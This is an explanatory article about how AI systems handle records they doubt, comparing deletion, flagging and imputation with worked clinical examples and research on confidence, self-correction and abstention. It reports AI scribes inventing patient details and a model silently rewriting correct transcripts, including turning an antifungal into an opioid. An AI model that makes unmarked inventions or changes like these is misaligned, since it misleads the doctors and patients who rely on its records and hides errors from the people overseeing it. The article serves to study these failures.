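# Deleting, flagging or imputing: what an AI system should do when it doubts its own record

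## What can a system do with an entry it no longer trusts?

AI systems write many records that people and other programs later rely on. A record here is anything a system has written down for later use, such as a meeting transcript, a note of a doctor's visit, the label on a photograph, or a line in an assistant's long-term memory about how a client likes her invoices. The system makes each record from a source, such as audio, a conversation or a raw log.

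Entries go wrong when software transcribes a spoken word incorrectly, a fact goes out of date, or two notes contradict each other. Saying that a system "no longer trusts" an entry need only mean that a later check found the entry unlikely to be right.

Such checks are now routine. Probably the most common is a language model (a program that reads and generates text) checking a draft transcript from speech recognition software for mistakes. Similar checks apply to the notes that many AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) accumulate from one session to the next. *Dreams*, a manual page from the AI company Anthropic, describes a job that reads an agent's stored notes alongside up to 100 past sessions, merges duplicates, and replaces stale or contradicted entries with the latest value. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), customers can let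 this job update the memory automatically or review the changes first.

Old labels can be reviewed too. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) reports a from-scratch relabelling of the 50,000 validation images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs for testing image recognition, which found that about 12% of the old labels were wrong. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports errors in roughly 42% of the entries examined in two collections of logic problems, and describes a method that uses a language model to direct human reviewers to the entries most likely to be faulty.

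Sometimes the check resolves the doubt and the system can correct the entry. Deciding what to do is harder when doubt remains.

### One dose, five versions

A clinic might use an ambient scribe, software that records and transcribes a consultation, then drafts the doctor's note from the transcript. After one visit, the scribe writes "sertraline 50 mg", a dose of an antidepressant. That evening, it checks the note against the recording and finds that the noise of a scraping chair obscures the dose. The doctor might have said "fifty", but the last prescription on file, from March, was for 25 mg.

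The case is invented but plausible. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) found that 18.5% of clinicians' safety-related feedback about their scribes concerned wrong medication names, doses or instructions. Doses are prone to error because audio-only software doesn't capture what is printed on the packet, as *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) points out, and a mistake in the transcript carries over into the note.

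The assistant could leave any of these in the file:

1. **Deleted without trace:** "sertraline"
2. **Deleted with a tombstone:** "sertraline [dose removed 12 June, recording unclear]"
3. **Flagged:** "sertraline 50 mg [dose unclear at 03:12]"
4. **Imputed with a mark:** "sertraline 25 mg [inferred from March prescription; dose unclear at 03:12]"
5. **Imputed without a mark:** "sertraline 25 mg"

Deleting an entry removes it. A tombstone is a marker that records when and why something was deleted, but not its content. Flagging keeps the entry, or leaves a gap, with a visible mark that it is doubtful or missing. The assistant could just as well have dropped the figure and left only the bracket.

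Human transcribers have long flagged passages they doubt. The Columbia Center for Oral History Research's *Oral History Transcription Style Guide* (2022) tells them to write "[unclear]" where they cannot make out or verify the words, so that a second person can check the passage against the recording. Neither of them may cut a doubtful passage, since that decision belongs to the interviewee and the people running the project.

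To impute is to fill in an inferred value where a value is missing or distrusted. The term comes from survey statistics. Statistics Canada's guideline *Imputation* applies it to missing, invalid or inconsistent data, and lists among the methods the one our assistant used, carrying an earlier value forward. That method is risky here because doctors often raise a dose in steps and are likely to say the new dose aloud. If the doctor raised the dose from 25 mg to 50 mg at this visit, the assistant has replaced a correct entry with an outdated one.

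That risk is the same in versions 4 and 5, but version 4 is marked as an imputation, so a later reader knows that the figure is an inference and where it came from. Version 5 looks exactly like a dose that the doctor said and the software heard. *Data Editing and Imputation of Item Nonresponse*, a standard from the US government's education statistics agency, NCES, requires every imputed value in a data file to be clearly identified, and recommends a separate field that also names the method.

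The AI scribes that Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited in *One note in three* did not reliably follow this rule. They ran 142 consultations, some recorded and some scripted, through three commercial products and verified at least one failure in 31.3% of the 565 resulting notes. The failures included invented patient identities and dates, details for which the products had no patient record to draw on. Without those two kinds, the figure falls to 24.8%, so they were the only verified failure in about one note in fifteen. For some telephone consultations, the products wrote up the patient's history as a physical examination. The failure rate depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is (Fox and colleagues could move it between 28% and 97% on a sample of the notes), but the products' notes contain unmarked inventions regardless of how strictly they are reviewed.

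### Out of use, or destroyed

"Deleting" an entry can mean that the system stops consulting it while its content remains in storage, or that someone destroys the content.

The field's terms blur the difference between erasing an entry and keeping it in some form. In *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing the memory of AI agents, "delete" means to "remove or invalidate" information. In the survey *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026), "forgetting" includes removing a memory, but also giving it less weight, letting it expire, hiding it and archiving it. Most of these leave the content intact. So a doctor who learns that the assistant "deleted" the dose doesn't know whether anyone can get it back.

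Anthropic's memory product separates deleting a note from erasing its content. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains that every change to a note creates a version that nobody can alter, and that these versions remain after the note is deleted. Someone who deletes a note by mistake can find the last version and write its content back while that version is still available. The company keeps past versions for 30 days, and the most recent ones for longer. A separate command, "redact", removes the content from an old version but preserves the record of who did what and when, which is in effect a tombstone.

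A system that keeps versions can also supersede an entry, making a new entry current while keeping the old one and the link between them. The new entry can be an imputed value. The clinic's file could show 25 mg as the current value, marked as imputed, with the old value of 50 mg one click away. Statistics Canada similarly recommends keeping both the imputed and the unimputed values in surveys.

### Why everything hangs on the source

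Each of the five choices is fully reversible only if the source, here the recording, survives. A stored copy of the old entry is enough to restore "50 mg", but the clinic needs the recording to find out whether 50 mg was right. With the audio, it can repair even a deletion that left no trace by transcribing the visit again. Nobody can listen again to the passage marked "[dose unclear at 03:12]" once the recording is gone.

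In 2024, ABC News' *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* described Nabla's medical scribe, which was built on a speech recogniser known to make up text. More than 30,000 clinicians had started using it, and Nabla estimated that it had transcribed seven million visits. Nabla erased the original audio for "data safety reasons", so nobody could compare a transcript with what the patient and doctor had said.

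Having the source matters for the system as well as for the people checking it. In *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, correct its own draft transcripts with and without the audio. They then counted how many of the already perfect drafts the model spoiled.

| Speech | Correct drafts broken without the audio | With the audio |
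|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Russian speech on scientific topics | 31.9% | 2.6% |
| Russian audiobooks | 16.3% | 1.0% |
| English medical dictation | 12.8% | 2.3% |

One of the medical drafts correctly read "loss of hair", but the model, working without the audio, changed it to "loss of hearing". In a related test, the speaker said "oxiconazole", which treats fungal infections, and a separate recogniser garbled it as "oxyconosol". The model, given the garbled word, wrote "oxycontin", an opioid. Both changes were in effect unmarked imputations, because the model substituted a word that looked likelier and left no sign of the change.

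The comparison is imperfect because the model's instructions differed between the two conditions, though the text-only instructions were more cautious, which if anything should have reduced the damage. A second model, which seldom edited anything, did not show the same pattern. Guesses made without the audio were also sometimes correct. Gemini restored the drug name "Forxiga" from a misspelling that it left unchanged when it had the audio. A system working from text alone can therefore make good repairs, but it has no way to check them, and nobody else can check them once the audio is gone.

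While a conversation is still going on, a system can also ask the speaker. *Ask, Don't Guess* (Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi, 2026) describes a system that scores each word as it arrives and asks the speaker to repeat a stretch where repetition would probably help. This cut word errors by up to 24%. The clinic's assistant could have asked for the dose at 03:12, but by the evening its best chance of recovering the dose depends on the doctor remembering it.

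### Four tests of oversight

An overseer is a person responsible for checking and correcting what the system does, in this case the doctor who signs the note. Whatever the assistant does with the dose, four questions bear on her ability to do that job:

- Can she notice the doubt?
- Can she reach the source?
- Can she correct the entry?
- Can she undo the system's change?

They overlap with what Goel and colleagues ask for, which is that users can inspect what an agent's memory holds and where that came from, and have it corrected or deleted. The comparison of the five versions below assumes that the clinic keeps its recordings but not the earlier drafts of its notes.

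| Version | Notice the doubt | Reach the source | Correct the entry | Undo the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted without trace | Only if the missing dose catches her eye | Yes, but nothing sends her there | Only if she spots the gap | No, the figure is gone |
| Deleted with a tombstone | Yes | Yes, after searching the recording | Yes | No, the figure is gone |
| Flagged | Yes | Yes, at 03:12 | Yes | Yes, by removing the mark |
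| Imputed with a mark | Yes | Yes, at 03:12 | Yes | No, unless the mark also gives the old figure |
| Imputed without a mark | No | Yes, but nothing sends her there | Only if she happens to remember the dose | No, the old figure is gone |

Flagging works best and unmarked imputation works worst, at least for a single dose in a single note. Traceless deletion is slightly better than unmarked imputation in this example only because a drug without a dose looks incomplete, and a pharmacist would probably query it. If the assistant had deleted the whole line about sertraline, there would be no gap to see.

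The answers also depend on what the clinic stores. If it kept every earlier draft, every answer in the last column would be "yes". The first column wouldn't change, because a version history is useful only to someone with a reason to open it. If the clinic erased its recordings, the second column would be "no" for all five versions, and any correction would depend on the doctor's memory or a call to the patient.

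Doing well on the tests means more work for the doctor. One bracket takes half a minute to deal with, but a note with forty of them takes much longer. The tests also leave out the patient's interest in having some information permanently destroyed.

### Three bodies of research

Three fields have studied parts of this problem, mostly without reference to one another.

Selective prediction is the study of when a predictor should abstain, which means declining to give an output on a case and often passing the case to a person. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow, who weighed the harm of a wrong answer against the harm of giving none. Abstaining can avoid wrong answers, but it lowers coverage, the share of cases on which the system gives an output. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026)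 applies the same trade-off to language models.

Missing-data statistics developed around surveys, where people skip questions or give impossible answers. One of its working rules, from Ivan Fellegi and Tim Holt in 1976, is to change as few of a respondent's answers as possible to make the record consistent. Another is to keep track of which values are imputed. Statistics Canada warns that analyses can mislead when they treat imputed values as observed ones.

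Research on agent memory is much newer. Goel and colleagues divide a memory system's work into four operations: retain, recall, delete and consolidate. Consolidation means rewriting many past experiences or notes into fewer, more general memories. This rewriting can itself introduce errors, as the title of *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) indicates.

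## Can an AI system tell which of its own entries are wrong?

The clinic's assistant needs a reason to doubt a dose before it can delete, flag or replace it. In the example, the reason was the noise of a chair. Most wrong entries come with no such clue, so the system has to estimate how likely each entry is to be right. Researchers call this estimate confidence, and they can get it from a language model in several ways.

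### Where a confidence score comes from

Language models write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a probability for every possible next token. When the assistant writes the dose, its model might give "50" a probability of 0.7 and "25" a probability of 0.2. These probabilities take no extra computation, but many companies don't release them. They also reflect uncertainty about wording as well as facts. A model that always names Paris as the capital of France may still divide its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", so the probability of either wording understates the model's certainty about the answer.

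Another way is to ask the model for a percentage along with its answer, which any model that can follow instructions can give. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues proposed a mixture of the two methods, known as P(True). The model is given its own answer next to some alternatives and has to judge whether the answer is true. The score is the probability it assigns to the word "True".

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured how much a model's answers to the same question agree. Their method asks the question ten times and groups answers with the same meaning, treating two answers as equivalent if each implies the other. The score, semantic entropy, measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. Its simpler version is −Σ p ln p, where p is each group's share of the answers. Ten answers with one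 meaning score 0, a nine-to-one split scores 0.33, and an even split between two meanings scores 0.69.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the methods by AUROC, the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen right answer as more trustworthy than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, against 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for a score based on token probabilities alone. The models tested, such as LLaMA 2, are long out of date, and P(True) seemed to improve with model size.

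Even with better models, checking whether repeated attempts agree cannot catch an error that occurs every time. If a speech recogniser always turns "fifteen" into "fifty", ten attempts will agree on "fifty". Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not detect such consistent errors, and MIT Jameel Clinic's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* describes the same problem with repeated questioning in general.

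### Calibration, worked on ten doses

Confidence scores are well calibrated if they match how often entries are correct, so that about 70% of the entries scored at 70% are correct. Suppose a file holds ten doses, seven of them correct, and three checkers score them.

| Checker | Confidence given | Average confidence minus share right | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% to all ten | +25 points | 0.27 | 0.50 |
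| B | 70% to all ten | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| C | 100% to five right doses, 40% to the other five | 0 | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The Brier score takes the difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), squares it, and averages over all entries. A lower score is better. Checker A's three confident mistakes raise its score a lot, because each adds 0.95² to the total before averaging.

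B and C are both perfectly calibrated, but to find all three errors the doctor would have to check all ten doses with B and only five with C. A system that has to choose which entries to flag therefore needs scores that separate right entries from wrong ones, which calibration alone doesn't guarantee.

### How well recent models do

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 commercial models from 2025 and early 2026, and asked for a percentage with each answer. Somebody who guesses blindly among four options and always says 25% would get a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did much better, at 0.103, about level with a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105).

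Five of the fifteen models did worse than the blind guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 although it was one of Google's newest models, and nearly all its ratings were either close to 25% or above 80%. Larger models were generally better calibrated than smaller ones of the same generation, so a company that runs its nightly memory check on a smaller, cheaper model may get much poorer estimates of doubt.

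In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), a model answered a question and rated its confidence. Then, in a separate step that the first prompt hadn't mentioned, it had to choose between passing the answer to a user and replying "I don't know". The rating predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. In four models that answer without writing out their reasoning first, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities. Stated confidence showed the same tendency in four reasoning models, which reason in writing before they answer.

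If this holds for records, "95% sure" on a dose mostly indicates that the system would leave the dose in the note.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. *ConfidenceBench* mixes arithmetic that nearly every model gets right with questions that nobody could answer without being there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. A model can score well by telling these kinds of question apart. Kumaran measured confidence within one set of questions at a time, which is probably closer to the clinic's problem, because one dose looks much like another.

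*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity contains a well-calibrated signal of whether its answer is right, but that its stated confidence follows an almost unrelated signal. Steering the second signal to match the first reduced the calibration error. A clinic that rents a model over the internet can't do this because it can't access the model's internals. It could run a small model on its own computers, but *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, when simply asked for a percentage, give near-maximum confidence ratings more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

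### Does rereading help?

A system can also reread an entry and decide whether to change it, instead of scoring it. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction when the model gets no new information, such as a recording, a search result or a comment from a person. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models of the time struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that their answers sometimes got worse after they tried.

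Models' difficulty in correcting errors depended partly on where the errors appeared. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted identical mistakes, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model could then continue. Across 14 open models (models that anyone can download), the success rate was on average 64.5% lower when the mistake was in the model's own reply.

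The models had the knowledge to fix these mistakes. Adding the word "Wait" after the error closed most of the gap. Tsui traces the problem to training examples, which rarely show a mistake being made and then corrected. Reasoning models, whose training material is full of such corrections, showed little or no gap.

The 64.5% applies only to planted errors. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made themselves and presented them as the user's, the models still missed most of them, catching only 4.3% to 10.8%. The blind spot may also matter less for old records than for a draft in progress, because the model usually receives a stored note as material to read.

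But seeing its old answer can make a model less likely to change it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) had Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, choose between two latitudes for a city, then answer again with or without advice that supposedly came from another model. It changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when a placeholder hid the first answer and in 13.1% when the first answer was visible. When the first answer was visible and the model received no advice, it never changed its answer.

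In a much easier task, the researchers replaced the visible first answer with a wrong one, and the model changed it about three quarters of the time, so it wasn't simply copying.

Contrary advice pushed the model too far the other way. When the first answer was hidden, it moved the model's confidence about two and a half times as far as the advice's stated accuracy justified, while supporting advice had roughly the right effect. So a memory check that shows a model its old note and asks whether to keep it could let too many bad notes through, while a check that also shows a newer, contradictory note could lead the model to discard too many good ones.

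### What later models have changed

Rereading now works well on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models and found the largest gains on logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. On those puzzles, rereading removed about two thirds of the errors on average and, at worst, turned 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong.

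The gains shrank when checking was harder. On expert-level exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of all its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong. In a word game with no single correct answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, which slightly lowered its score. Most records are more like the exam questions than the logic puzzles. The words "sertraline 50 mg" don't show whether the doctor said them, and a model that rereads the note without the audio has no more to check it against than Gemini did when it introduced errors into correct transcripts.

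Records also differ from exam questions in that most entries are right to begin with. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula that shows why this matters. Call the share of wrong answers that revision repairs the recovery rate, and the share of right answers that it spoils the harm rate. If a is the share of answers that were right at the start, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × recovery rate − a × harm rate

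On yes-or-no questions about short texts, the open model Llama 3.1 70B repaired 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled 5.4% of its right ones. In a file of 1,000 entries of which 950 are right, the same rates would repair about 18 entries and spoil about 51. Rereading would improve the file only if fewer than about 87% of its entries were right. Olmo 3.1 32B spoiled only 1.4% of its right answers and gained accuracy in the test, but at its rates the same file would still lose about 14 right entries while repairing 10 wrong ones. Real records would have other rates, but the larger the share of entries that are right, the smaller the share of them a check can spoil before it does more harm than good.

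Zhang tested 29 open models. Revising every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on the reading questions and for 10 of 28 on school mathematics. In a separate comparison of five instructions on the reading questions, all five lowered accuracy on average, and those that most strongly urged a different answer added more errors than corrections. An instruction such as "find the mistakes in this file" might do the same, because it implies that there are some.

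Revising only where the first answer shows signs of trouble can help. On the reading questions, such a filter raised Qwen2.5 7B, another open model, from 80.8% to 86.0%, whereas revising everything dropped it to 72.3%. But on questions about cause and effect, the filter blocked every useful repair for Qwen3 Coder, which stayed at 56.1% when revising everything would have raised it to 83.7%. Zhang treats the filter results as exploratory because the surviving records don't show that every filter was tested on fresh questions.

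### An audit of 400 memories

All these experiments use questions or puzzles. An agent's memory is messier, because one note can draw on remarks made weeks apart. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, examined 400 notes that AI agents had written about long conversations, 200 from each of two public collections. Their audit, DerivAudit, tests whether the conversation up to the time of each note supports it.

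The method first split each note into the claims that must all be true for the note to be correct. For example, "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" requires a move to Boston, a new job, and evidence that the job caused the move. Two instances of a language model judged each claim independently, and a third settled their disagreements. Human reviewers agreed with 96% of the judgements in a sample.

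The audit judged each note twice. The first time, the judges saw only the passages that the agent cited when it wrote the note. The second time, they also saw up to 12 more passages that a keyword search found in the earlier conversation. On the citations alone, 42.5% of the notes in one collection and 51.0% in the other lacked sufficient support. For about 60% of these, the wider history supplied the missing support, so the note was sound but the agent had cited too little. A system that deleted every note with inadequate citations would mostly have deleted good ones.

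After the wider search, 17–21% of all notes were still unsupported, although the search may have missed some evidence. The errors are easy to overlook. One person hoped to set up a sports academy, but the agent wrote that she was "actively building" it. Tim was learning the violin and had been playing the piano for four months, but the agent wrote that he had been learning the violin for about four months. The judges accepted this note when they saw only the cited passages, but rejected it when they saw more of the conversation.

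Such slips accumulate when agents rewrite their notes. Liu and Zhao followed notes through repeated rounds of extraction and consolidation and counted drift in an event's recorded time and in its status as planned, uncertain or done.

| Model that wrote the notes | Timing changed, first extraction | Timing changed, round four | Certainty changed, first extraction | Certainty changed, round four |
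|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 8.4% | 69.7% | 15.8% | 78.1% |
| Qwen | 7.0% | 91.1% | 12.0% | 92.6% |

The rounds also differed in their notes, citations and settings, so the figures can't show how much of the drift the rewriting caused. They do suggest that wording such as "might" or "plans to" is an unreliable way to record doubt.

### What the checkers let through

Liu and Zhao also had three open models decide which notes an agent should store. The history supported 313 of the 391 notes with a clear verdict, and either contradicted or did not support the other 78. Each model checked the notes in three ways: against the citations alone, against the wider history, and against the wider history with a list of everything the note asserted.

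| Checker | Evidence | Unsupported notes accepted | Supported notes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | Citations | 84.6% | 90.4% |
| | Wider history | 80.8% | 90.1% |
| | Wider history and list | 76.9% | 90.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Citations | 66.7% | 83.7% |
| | Wider history | 76.9% | 97.1% |
| | Wider history and list | 59.0% | 93.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Citations | 83.3% | 94.6% |
| | Wider history | 89.7% | 97.4% |
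| | Wider history and list | 88.5% | 97.4% |

Even the best combination accepted 59% of the unsupported notes, and the worst accepted nearly 90%. More history generally helped the models keep good notes, especially those with poor citations, but on its own it also made Gemma and Llama accept more of the bad ones.

A bad note often combines true details incorrectly, and a longer history contains more true details to combine. In constructed examples where the history contained the plausible details, Qwen accepted 65–88% of invalid notes, depending on the method of checking. It accepted 0–10% when irrelevant passages of the same length replaced those details.

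Making the check more thorough can also make it less accurate. In one test, the models had to confirm four additional true facts along with each valid note. The notes stayed the same, but the additional facts cut Gemma's acceptance rate from 93.3% to 2.6% and Llama's from 97.4% to 35.5%, while Qwen's hardly changed.

Both kinds of mistake do harm later. A distorted note raised the rate of wrong answers by 84 to 93 percentage points compared with a correct one, on questions the distortion affected. Removing a valid note raised the failure rate by 93 to 99.5 points on questions that needed it.

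With the wider history and the list, Qwen rejected 47 notes, of which 29 were sound. A system that deleted all 47 would lose more good notes than bad ones. Flagging them instead would keep the notes, though a person would waste some time on 29 false alarms. Gemma did better with the same evidence, rejecting 51 notes, of which 19 were sound.

A note that passes the check is only slightly more likely to be supported than an unchecked one. Before checking, 20% of the notes were unsupported, compared with 17% of those Qwen accepted and 14% of those Gemma accepted. Larger commercial models might do better, but Liu and Zhao didn't test any as checkers. With checkers like these, an overseer who looked only at flagged notes would miss most of the unsupported ones.

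## How doubtful must an output be before it is withheld?

Even if the clinic's assistant has a usable confidence score for every dose it hears, it needs a threshold score below which it leaves the dose out of the note and asks the doctor. A high threshold stops more wrong doses but also sends the doctor many doses that were right.

### Chow's rule

In papers from 1957 and 1970, when the problem was getting machines to read characters, C. K. Chow worked out where to set the threshold for withholding an output.

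Say that a wrong answer costs 1 and that abstaining costs d, some fraction of that. Let p be the chance that the answer is right. Answering costs nothing if the answer is right and 1 if it is wrong, which averages out at 1 − p. Abstaining costs d either way. Answering is therefore cheaper when 1 − p < d, or

p > 1 − d

If asking the doctor is a tenth as bad as recording a wrong dose, the assistant should record the dose only when it is more than 90% sure. If asking is three tenths as bad, the threshold falls to 70%. When there are only two possible answers, abstaining stops being worthwhile once it is half as bad as a wrong answer, because the likelier answer always has at least an even chance of being right.

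The rule also caps the error rate, because every answer that passes has less than a d chance of being wrong. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) point out in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* that one can therefore limit errors by choosing a matching d. Setting d to 0.05 keeps the error rate below 5%.

All of this assumes that p is accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) showed that a single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities are inaccurate. For example, if a system is overconfident about drug names and underconfident about dates, one threshold for both would let through wrong drug names and withhold correct dates.

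Fumera and colleagues propose a separate threshold for each category instead of a single one for all. They tested this on remote-sensing images of farmland near Feltwell, England, which a program had to classify as carrots, potatoes, sugar beets, stubble or bare soil. Separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single one when the program withheld its answer in up to 20% of cases. The gain is probably somewhat inflated, because they tuned the thresholds on the same data they used for the test, which favours the method with more thresholds to tune.

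### Ten doses and two measures

Two measures describe what a threshold does. Coverage, in this case, is the share of doses that the assistant writes down. Selective risk is the error rate among those doses, so a wrong dose that the assistant withholds doesn't count towards it.

In another set of ten doses, seven are again right, but each has a different score: 98%, 95%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 65%, 60%, 50%, 40% and 37%. The scores average 70%, so overall they are neither too high nor too low. The doses scored 95%, 65% and 40% are wrong. The assistant writes down the doses with the highest scores and withholds the rest.

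| Doses written down | Wrong among them | Coverage | Selective risk | Right doses withheld | Total cost if d = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 100% | 30% | 0 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 2 | 80% | 25% | 1 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1 | 50% | 20% | 3 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 30% | 33% | 5 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 0% | 6 | 2.7 |

With d at 0.3, Chow's threshold is 70%. That leaves five doses in the note, and no other cut-off is cheaper here.

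The wrong dose with a score of 95% is a problem for any threshold. If the assistant withholds more than five doses, it removes correct ones from the note and keeps this one, so the error rate rises. To remove the wrong dose, the assistant has to withhold nine doses out of ten. One of Chow's main results was that, with exact probabilities and enough cases, lower coverage would never mean higher risk.

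Often nobody can say what d is. How many minutes of a doctor's evening are worth one wrong dose? Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a self-driving car and ask the reader to imagine pricing each time the autopilot hands back control. There are two ways around this:

- Fix the highest acceptable risk and withhold as little as possible. If the clinic accepts a risk of 20%, the assistant can write down five of the ten doses.
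- Fix the coverage and take the lowest risk available. If the doctor has time to look at two doses, coverage is 80% and the risk is 25%.

Franc, Prusa and Voracek proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) that these two approaches and Chow's all lead to the same strategy. The system ranks cases by expected loss and withholds its output for those above a threshold, choosing at random, if necessary, among cases exactly at the threshold. A clinic can therefore start from whichever number it knows, and the doctor's time is probably the easiest to know.

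### How much checking a guarantee takes

A threshold that gave 1% errors last month may have done so by chance. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method accounts for this by using a statistical upper bound on the error rate. It ranks a sample of cases with known answers by a trained classifier's confidence, then searches for a threshold that withholds as little as possible while keeping that bound below the target.

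They tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with a network that got about 6.5% of them wrong when it answered every time. Each target was meant to hold with 99.9% probability.

| Target error rate | Coverage on new photographs | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |

Getting the error rate below 5% meant withholding only 4% of the photographs, but getting it below 1% meant withholding 21%. Removing the last few errors also means withholding many right answers, because they have equally low scores.

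The clinic would also need doses with known answers, which means comparing notes with recordings. Under the formula behind the bound, somebody has to check about 300 doses above a preset threshold and find no mistakes to be 95% sure that fewer than 1% of such doses are wrong. The guarantee covers only cases like those in the sample, so the clinic has to check again if it changes its microphones or opens a branch where patients speak another dialect.

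A fair comparison between systems also holds coverage equal. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* compares two imaginary models, one that attempts 5% of the questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that attempts 80% and gets 90% of those right. Of all the questions, the first model answers 0.05% wrongly and about 5% correctly, while the second answers 8% wrongly and 72% correctly. These figures don't show which model is better at recognising its own mistakes, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% it was surest of.

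A cautious model does not necessarily make fewer mistakes when it does answer. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave models 300 claims to judge, all with the same evidence. In one model family, the smaller model judged 186 claims correctly and the larger judged 156 correctly. The larger model declined to decide far more often and was no more accurate when it did decide.

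### Who takes over?

Chow's d is the same for every case. But when a system abstains, somebody usually has to deal with the case, and they can be wrong too. In learning to defer, the penalty for abstaining depends on how well that person is likely to do.

*Predict Responsibly* (2017) replaces the fixed d with the next decision-maker's own loss, plus an optional charge for passing the case on. Suppose the doctor gets a dose right with probability h, and passing it to her costs k, again as a fraction of an error. Passing it on then costs (1 − h) + k, so the assistant should write the dose itself when

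p > h − k

Let k be 0.05. If the doctor can listen to the recording and is right 98% of the time, the assistant should write only the doses it is more than 93% sure of. If the recording is gone and by evening she remembers doses correctly 80% of the time, the threshold drops to 75%. If h, the doctor's accuracy, is the same for every dose, this is Chow's rule with d = (1 − h) + k.

The method is most useful when h varies from case to case. A dose that both the doctor and the assistant find hard to make out may not be worth passing on, even if the assistant's confidence is low. A brand name that the assistant has never seen but the doctor prescribes every week is well worth passing on.

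The same person can also become less reliable during a shift. Mou and Wynn (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, note that most earlier methods treat the expert's reliability as fixed, although tiredness and bias change it. Their system uses the expert's recent record to decide whether to pass them the next case. In tests on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech detection, it adapted to such changes better than earlier methods. The approach assumes that somebody finds out soon afterwards whether the expert was right, but a clinic may only find out when the patient comes back.

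*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) describes a system that receives a language model's answers, each with a confidence level, and either accepts them or sends them to an expert who has a queue and can review only so many. How accurate the answers are at each confidence level is unknown at first. The system can estimate this only from the expert's finished reviews, so answers accepted without review don't improve the estimate.

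If the system starts out believing that answers with a score of 80% are reliable, it may never send any for review and so never discover that half are wrong. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* reports that a pessimistic starting point matters for this reason. When every confidence level is clearly worth accepting or clearly worth deferring, its algorithm's extra loss, compared with knowing the accuracies from the start, grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries. Near the boundary, the algorithm needs many more reviews to tell which side a level is on, and in the worst case the extra loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of queries.

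### Who gets the better answers?

Abstaining usually lowers the average error rate, but the benefit can be very uneven across groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), using five image and text datasets in which a misleading clue often accompanies the right answer. They looked separately at the groups of cases where the clue points to the wrong answer.

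In one dataset, the model had to judge how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other, and words such as "not" were the misleading clue. When the model answered everything, it was right 65% of the time on the worst group and 77% on the second worst. When it answered only the half it was surest of, those figures rose to 75% and 95%, which widened the gap between the groups from 12 to 20 points.

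In another dataset, the task was to tell from photographs whether celebrities were blond. The model did worst on blond men, who made up 1,387 of the 162,770 training examples. Even with no answers withheld, it was right about them less than half the time, and it was often very sure of its wrong answers. Its accuracy on this group fell as it abstained more, because withholding the uncertain answers removed many of the right ones and left the wrong answers it was sure of.

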